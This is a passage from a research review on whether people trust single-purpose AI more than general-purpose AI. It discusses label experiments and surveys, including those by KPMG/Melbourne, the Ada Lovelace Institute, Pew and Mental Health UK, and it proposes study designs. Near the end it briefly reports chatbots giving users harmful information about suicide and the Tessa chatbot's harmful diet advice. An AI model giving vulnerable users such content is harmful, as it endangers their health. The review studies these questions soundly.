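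People may also have changed their minds about general-purpose machines. In 2010, shoppers had little reason to expect a program that covered everything to be good at any one thing. Liu, Gai and Klesse (2025) report in *Intelligence Extension* that when a service expands into a new field, such as from films to music recommendations, trust falls less if the provider is an AI system than if it is a person. They attribute this to a belief that AI has more "fluid" intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems rather than knowledge built up in one field.

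That belief could help ChatGPT match a specialist. It may be partly correct, since general-purpose models have beaten dedicated clinical tools on medical questions. However, trust in the AI providers still fell, though by less. A general change in beliefs would also have affected the Chinese participants, who took part in the same summer.

The difference in tasks is a better explanation. The Americans could read the advice and judge whether it sounded sensible. The Chinese participants learned that an AI had helped with a diagnosis but saw no comparable advice, so they had to rely more on the description of the system. A label should matter most when people have little other information. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same label and showing the advice only to some. The television study does not fit this explanation well, because its viewers saw the programmes in full and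 still responded to the label.

The small samples in the older studies may explain some of their positive results. With 62 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Small studies that reach statistical significance therefore tend to overestimate effects, and journals have often preferred to publish positive results. With around 500 people per group, Landrum and colleagues could reliably detect an effect about a third of that size. The Chinese sample was larger still, but its participants were recruited through personal networks and were mostly young city-dwellers with degrees, so they may not represent Chinese patients.

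None of these explanations accounts for every result. Most likely, a specialist label can raise trust, but the effect is often small and may disappear when people can judge the system's work for themselves.

### What labels alone cannot show

An experiment that changes only a system's label can show that the label alone raises trust, but not that people are wrong to trust a system that really is limited. A trial in which sugar pills relieve pain does not show that aspirin is useless, because people who take aspirin may benefit both from the drug and from expecting it to work. Trust in a limited system could likewise depend on both the label and the limit, and label experiments cannot measure the limit's effect because they never change it.

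Someone who at first trusts a labelled system might stop trusting it as soon as an inspection finds that it has exceeded its limit. Relying on the label might also be sensible where regulators punish false labels, because the label would then be evidence of the limit.

The American result doesn't show that people are indifferent to limits either. The AI nurse was described as an expert in health, but not as a system limited to health. A patient might think the AI nurse and ChatGPT equally competent and still prefer to give her records to a system that could use them only for her care, but the experiment did not measure that preference.

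Han, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Agent Type and Feedback Style on Self-Directed Learning*, gave 51 postgraduate students feedback from general-purpose agents and from agents customised for designing lessons. The customised agents' feedback was more accurate and specific. Students trusted these agents more when the feedback was clear and suited the task, and they chose which suggestions to adopt by how accurate the suggestions seemed. This suggests that trust depended on the feedback itself, but because the system and its description changed together, the design cannot rule out a separate effect of knowing that an agent was a specialist.

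### Varying the label and the limit separately

Two experiments have come closer by varying a cue and the quality of the answers independently. In part of *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 100 participants rated medical answers from doctors, an accurate AI or an inaccurate AI. A randomly chosen label attributed the answers to a doctor, AI or a doctor with AI assistance. The labels generally had little effect, although participants found the accurate AI's answers more trustworthy when the label named a doctor.

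In another part of the work, people were not significantly more or less likely to seek further medical attention after an inaccurate AI answer than after a doctor's answer. Participants in an experiment on limits might likewise not notice a change in the system.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) dealt with this by having participants rate their trust in a chatbot before and after learning whether its answer was correct. The answer was about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and was shown with one of several indicators of the chatbot's reliability or with none. The same method could show how people react to learning whether a limit holds.

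An experiment on limits could use two versions of an assistant that explains prescriptions. Software would let one version open only the patient's list of medicines, while the other could open the whole medical file and pass details to an advertiser. Both would use the same model and give the same answers about medicines. The researchers would tell half the users of each version that the assistant was limited to medicines, and the other half that it was a general health assistant.

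Participants would use invented records, so that nobody's real data was at risk. To give them something to lose, the researchers could pay a bonus and deduct money whenever the assistant passed on a detail. After each session, participants could inspect a record of the files it had opened. The main measure would be how many of ten optional health details they chose to share in the final session. These invented results show two possible outcomes:

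| Label | Real limit | Details shared if trust follows the label | Details shared if trust follows the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines only | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Medicines only | No | 7 | 3 |
| General assistant | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| General assistant | No | 4 | 3 |

The label's effect is the average of the first two rows minus the average of the last two. The limit's effect is the average of the two "yes" rows minus the average of the two "no" rows. In the first outcome, the label adds three details and the limit adds none, so trust in the limit is unwarranted. In the second, the label adds half a detail and the limit adds three and a half, so most of the trust depends on what the assistant can do.

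If the results resembled the first outcome, the researchers would still need to know whether participants had ignored the record of opened files or never looked at it. They could hide the record from a random half of each group. If the limit affected sharing only among people who could see the record, people would have to be able to see that the system was limited before the limit could lead them to trust it.

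The researchers should also measure how often participants follow the assistant's advice about medicines without checking it. The two versions give equally good advice, so the limit is no reason to follow one more than the other. If participants followed the limited version more often anyway, they would be treating a restriction on access as evidence of accuracy.

Such an experiment would need about 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.2 standard deviations, for either the label or the limit. Testing whether the label makes people respond less to the limit would take about four times as many, for a difference of the same size. The researchers would also have to give some participants a false description and explain this to them afterwards.

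## Surveys of trust in specific and open-ended AI

Population surveys isolate the effect of a label less well than experiments do, but they reach far more people and cover uses of AI that already affect them. Several include both AI for one kind of work, such as reading medical scans, and general-purpose models or AI as a whole. If a narrow purpose makes people trust AI more, they should tend to rate the specific uses as more trustworthy.

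### Healthcare, hiring and AI in general

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. The University of Melbourne ran the study and funded it jointly with the consulting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of four topics: healthcare AI, human resources AI, generative AI or AI in general. Participants read a short description and rated how willing they were to trust the system on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing".

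| System | Willing to trust | Neither | Unwilling to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare AI | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| AI in general | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Generative AI | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| Human resources AI | 42% | 19% | 39% |

Healthcare AI was the most trusted of the four in 42 of the 47 countries. Human resources AI also has a narrow purpose, but it ranked last.

Suppose that having a specific use changes trust by the same *s* percentage points in healthcare and human resources, compared with generative AI. Let *h* be the effect of everything else about healthcare AI and *r* the effect of everything else about human resources AI. Then *s* + *h* = 8 and *s* + *r* = −2, so *h* − *r* = 10. Features other than scope must therefore account for the whole 10-point difference between the two specific uses.

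But two equations can't determine three unknowns, so *s* could be almost anything. If *s* were zero, healthcare's other features would add 8 points. If it were 6, they would add only 2, and people's dislike of AI in hiring would subtract 8. The low rating for human resources AI shows that people don't always trust specific AI more, but a narrow purpose could still increase trust a little.

Neither system was as narrow as the eye-screening device IDx-DR. The description of healthcare AI covered diagnosing disease, choosing treatments and predicting patients' health. The description of human resources AI covered selecting job applicants, identifying employees likely to perform well and predicting who would quit. Doctors would use the healthcare AI and managers the human resources AI, according to the descriptions, so an employee might reasonably expect the first to serve the patient and the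 second to serve the manager.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people trust healthcare AI more because better diagnosis benefits them directly and because they generally trust medical professionals. This is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because the descriptions did not vary these features separately.

Trust varied much more by country than by type of AI. Across all four topics, the share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria.

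### Specific uses in Britain and America

*How do people feel about AI?*, a survey by two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, covered a wider range of uses. The institutes surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024, drawing them from a panel that recruits people at random. Each participant rated how beneficial eight uses of AI seemed and, separately, how much each use concerned them. These ratings don't measure trust directly, since someone could see the benefits of a system without being willing to depend on it.

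| Use of AI | Beneficial | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose language models | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

Most respondents (86%) thought it beneficial to use AI to assess the risk of cancer from a scan, and perceived benefit exceeded concern by more for this than for any other use in the survey. But 64% worried that professionals would rely on the technology too much.

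The public thought far better of AI for cancer detection and facial recognition than of AI for welfare assessment, though all have a specific purpose. General-purpose models ranked in between. Pew Research Center found a similar spread among specific tasks in 2025. It reported that 74% of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather and 66% in developing new medicines, but only 46% in providing mental health support. Most saw no role for it in matchmaking or in advising people about their faith.

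The British survey's questions about two kinds of chatbot come closest to comparing general and specialised versions of the same technology, and the specialised version did much worse. However, the questions about general-purpose models covered them as a whole, and people mostly use them for everyday tasks such as looking things up. Mental health chatbots were described as products that respond to people's emotions and usually come from private companies, sometimes at a cost. A fairer comparison would cover both kinds of chatbot doing the same task, such as helping someone through a panic attack.

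People's openness to general-purpose models also depended on the task. While 67% had used them to search for answers or were open to doing so, 53% said the same about help with job applications. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that some people may be wary of using a general tool for a specialised task such as legal guidance, but adds that it can't tell from its data why people held back.

Attitudes to a use of AI can also change while its purpose stays the same. The share of people concerned about AI in welfare assessment rose from 44% in the institutes' 2022–23 survey to 59% in 2024, although the task had not become any broader. The two samples were not fully comparable, but a change this large is hard to explain by sampling alone.

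### Stakes, benefits, familiarity and institutions

Specific and open-ended uses differ in several ways that could affect people's answers, including how much harm a mistake could do. But high stakes do not always make people reject AI. A missed cancer and a wrongly refused benefit claim can both ruin someone's life, yet the public viewed AI for detecting cancer very differently from AI for assessing benefit claims.

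Trust may depend more on whether people expect an AI's mistakes to affect them. Commenting on a poll by Quinnipiac University (2025), Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor there, said that Americans resisted AI in decisions about jobs, loans and healthcare but were more open to it in policing. Triantoro suggested that people may see police use as protecting society rather than judging them personally. The British figures on facial recognition fit this explanation. Overall, 39% of people were concerned about it, compared with 52% of Asian people and 57% of Black people, who were also more worried than average that it could lead to false accusations.

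The benefits of some systems are also easier to see. In the British survey, 85% chose earlier detection as a benefit of AI in cancer screening. For welfare assessment, the most common choices were speed and convenience, at 52%, and saving money, at 43%, though claimants may not gain much from the government's savings.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment comparing trust in AI across fields. In March and April 2024, 1,491 American adults read three short texts, one each about language, medicine and personal relationships. Half read about advances in AI and half about other scientific advances. They then rated the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided" from 1 to 5.

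| Field | AI advance | Other scientific advance | How much less people trusted the AI advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An RNA-based treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 standard deviations |
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language from rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Relationships | Companion chatbots such as Replika | How brain chemicals affect romantic love | 1.22 standard deviations |

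The gap was not consistently larger for AI with a broader purpose. It was smallest for the cancer algorithm, which does one task, but largest for companion chatbots, whose purpose is more specific than GPT-4's. In medicine, a statistical analysis attributed about half of the gap to people being less excited about the AI advance than about the RNA treatment. It attributed almost none of the gap to differences in how well people felt they understood the two advances.

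The gaps in the other two fields are hard to interpret because the texts were about different kinds of things. Trusting a discovery about brain chemistry only requires believing it, while trusting Replika might require sharing intimate thoughts with a company's product. Part of the 1.22 gap may therefore reflect the difference between accepting a finding and relying on a service, which would exist even if the service did not use AI.

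The uses of AI also differ in how familiar they are. In Britain, 90% of people had heard of facial recognition in policing and 61% had heard of general-purpose language models, compared with 25% for mental health chatbots and 18% for AI in welfare assessment. People saw more benefit in the two uses they knew better. But 93% had heard of driverless cars, and 75% were concerned about them, more than about any of the other uses.

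People's answers also depend on who would be in charge of the system. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was the belief that existing laws and safeguards are adequate and that organisations will develop and use AI in the public interest. In the British survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. This fits Knowles and Richards's argument that the public mainly trusts the institutions around AI, since few people can assess the systems themselves.

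Researchers can't simply adjust for all these differences, because some of them may result from having a narrow purpose. People can easily picture how a cancer detector would help them and guess that a hospital would be responsible for it. It is much harder to say what a general assistant is good for or who is responsible for its mistakes. If researchers compared only systems with equally obvious benefits, they might remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.

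### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Another problem with questions about "AI in general" is that people may be thinking of different things. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, about three in ten named chatbots as the technology that first came to mind when they thought of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About one in ten named robots or science fiction, and similar shares named images and videos or generative AI.

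Many Americans, then, are largely thinking of general-purpose products when they answer questions about AI in general. This may be one reason Gillespie and colleagues found almost the same level of trust in AI in general as in generative AI, even though they defined AI more broadly for participants. Answers could also change over the years because people have a different product in mind.

People's metaphors for AI are less direct evidence of what they think it is. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and then measured their trust in AI with three questions. They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common groups were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, and a search engine, at 9%.

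People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more than others, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. If people distrusted AI because it seemed unlimited, those who compared it to an all-knowing god should have trusted it less. However, only 141 people made that comparison, and they may have trusted AI because they thought it knew a lot. The study also can't show whether a metaphor affects trust or merely reflects it. The groups of metaphors explained just 3% of the variation in trust beyond demographics and use of AI. How warm, competent and human-like the metaphors made AI seem explained another 6%.

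The "tool" group does not separate narrow systems from open-ended ones either, since it includes both calculators, which have one use, and Swiss Army knives, which have many. Cheng and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could re-sort the metaphors by how many uses each implies and test whether that predicts trust.

These surveys asked about systems that the researchers considered specific or general, but none asked participants how open-ended they thought a system was. Participants may have seen the systems differently. Someone who has only used ChatGPT to correct emails might think of it as a spelling checker.

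### Polls on controlling AI

Some polls ask whether AI should be under firmer control, which is close to asking whether it should be limited to particular jobs. The organisations behind them often favour one answer. The best-known example, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), surveyed 2,000 US adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Another 5% supported developing it as fast as possible.

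The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence and promotes "controllable AI tools" for specific problems in fields such as health and energy. Its poll shows wide support for caution, but not necessarily for narrow tools, since someone could want strict testing of superhuman AI and still hope to use it for everything once it passed.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the same limitation. The institute, which studies and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative in the survey, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch would be an enforced limit, but it could stop a system with many purposes as well as a system with only one.

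University polls suggest that many people want to limit AI's authority. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 survey in which 72% of Americans had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how people would want medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Only 3% wanted AI alone, while 81% wanted AI and a human together and 14% wanted a human alone.

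Most people wanted a human involved in reading scans, even though the job is narrow and respondents were asked to assume that AI was good at it. They may have thought that two readers would catch more than one would, rather than distrusting the AI. But their answers fit the Chinese experiment on medical labels, in which people cared more about whether the doctor or the AI decided than about whether the AI was a medical specialist.

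A more direct poll would make people choose between policies. One policy could allow companies to sell only AI built for particular jobs, and another could also allow general-purpose AI that had passed safety tests. The question would need to mention what people might lose under each policy, since many already use general-purpose chatbots.

### A vignette survey to isolate scope

In a vignette survey, participants read a short description of an imaginary case whose details researchers vary at random. Researchers could use this method to change an AI system's scope while keeping everything else the same.

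Suppose a survey describes two versions of software that checks forms for missing information. One version can only check forms. The other can also write, translate, answer questions and do many other tasks, but the organisation uses it only to check forms. Respondents are told that both versions make a mistake on two forms in every hundred, can open only the form being checked, and are free to use. Without these details, people might assume that the general system made more mistakes or could see more of their data, and the survey would measure the effects of those assumptions along with the effect of the system's range of abilities.

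The survey would also vary the four features that differ between real systems:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A mistake delays an appointment by a week | A mistake costs someone a month's income |
| Benefit | People get an answer the same day | The organisation saves staff time |
| Familiarity | Offices across the country have used the software for five years | The software is new this year |
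| Institution | A public hospital runs it | The person's employer runs it |

Two versions of each feature and two of scope make 32 possible descriptions. If each participant read one at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of scope by comparing everyone who read about a single-purpose system with everyone who read about a general one, because the other features would balance out between the two groups. About 3,200 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Testing whether scope matters more when an employer runs the system than when a hospital does would take about four times as many participants.

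Participants would separately rate how willing they were to rely on the software to check their own form and how confident they were that the organisation would use it for nothing else. If the single-purpose version scored higher only on the question about other uses, people would be responding sensibly to the limit. If it also scored higher on checking forms, they would be treating narrowness as evidence of accuracy.

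The last question would measure perceived open-endedness by asking how many kinds of task the software could do, from "only one" to "almost any". Some participants may not believe that any AI can do only the task it is described as doing. The answers would show how many doubted the description, and putting the question last would avoid drawing attention to scope earlier in the survey.

The researchers could then show each person the other version and ask which they prefer. People often judge things differently when they can compare them, and in everyday life they may find only one system or several to choose from. The survey would still measure only what people say about an imaginary form.

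### What people use

People often use AI that they say they don't trust. In 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees who used it at work rose from 54% to 67%. The 2022 survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT. The two surveys had different respondents, so they don't show that individuals became warier as they used AI more.

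Other results suggest that the users and the sceptics overlap. Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans under 30 used AI more than older people but were also more likely to expect it to harm society. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it.

Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust in AI and how often people use it, so differences in trust account for about 23% of the variation in use. Convenience probably accounts for some of the rest. Most employees who used AI at work chose free public tools such as ChatGPT over tools that their employer provided, and almost half admitted to breaking company policy or putting sensitive company information into public tools. The researchers treat willingness to share information with a system as a sign of trust in it, but these employees were mainly putting their employer at risk.

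Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a poll that the charity commissioned from the research company Censuswide. The poll surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in October and November 2025, and 37% said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of these users, 66% had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 29% had used dedicated mental health chatbots such as Wysa or Woebot.

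One explanation is that people trust the general-purpose products more. The British survey from a year earlier offers some support, since more people saw general-purpose models as beneficial than saw mental health chatbots that way. But the charity's published results do not include how much users trusted each kind, and using a product is weak evidence of preferring it.

Availability explains the difference at least as well. The most common reason users gave for turning to a chatbot was ease of access (41%), followed by long waits for mental health services and discomfort about talking to friends or family (24% each). Many of them probably already had a general-purpose chatbot on their phone, and they may not have known about mental health chatbots. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, people were 2.4 times as likely to have heard of general-purpose models as of mental health chatbots.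 In the charity's poll, people were 2.3 times as likely to have used general-purpose chatbots for support as mental health ones. The surveys were a year apart and asked different questions, so the similarity between the two ratios may be partly coincidence, but awareness alone could produce a difference of this size.

Some people had less choice than the poll implies, because Woebot closed its app at the end of June 2025, four months before the poll. Price could also matter, since the best-known general-purpose chatbots have free versions and some dedicated services charge. Cost is not among the published reasons, so its effect is unknown.

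The choice was not obviously a good one. Two thirds of users found chatbots beneficial, but 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide. The charity did not publish separate figures for the two kinds of chatbot, so the poll can't show whether the dedicated ones were safer. Dedicated chatbots can also cause harm, as Tessa's diet advice showed.

If people trust dedicated chatbots more, that trust was not enough to make most of them look for one. A health service could test this by offering people on a waiting list both a dedicated and a general-purpose chatbot for free, on the same web page, with a short, accurate description of each. If most people then chose the dedicated chatbot, the poll's result would mainly reflect price and availability. The service could also charge a random half of them a small fee for the dedicated chatbot and see how many switched to the general-purpose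 one.
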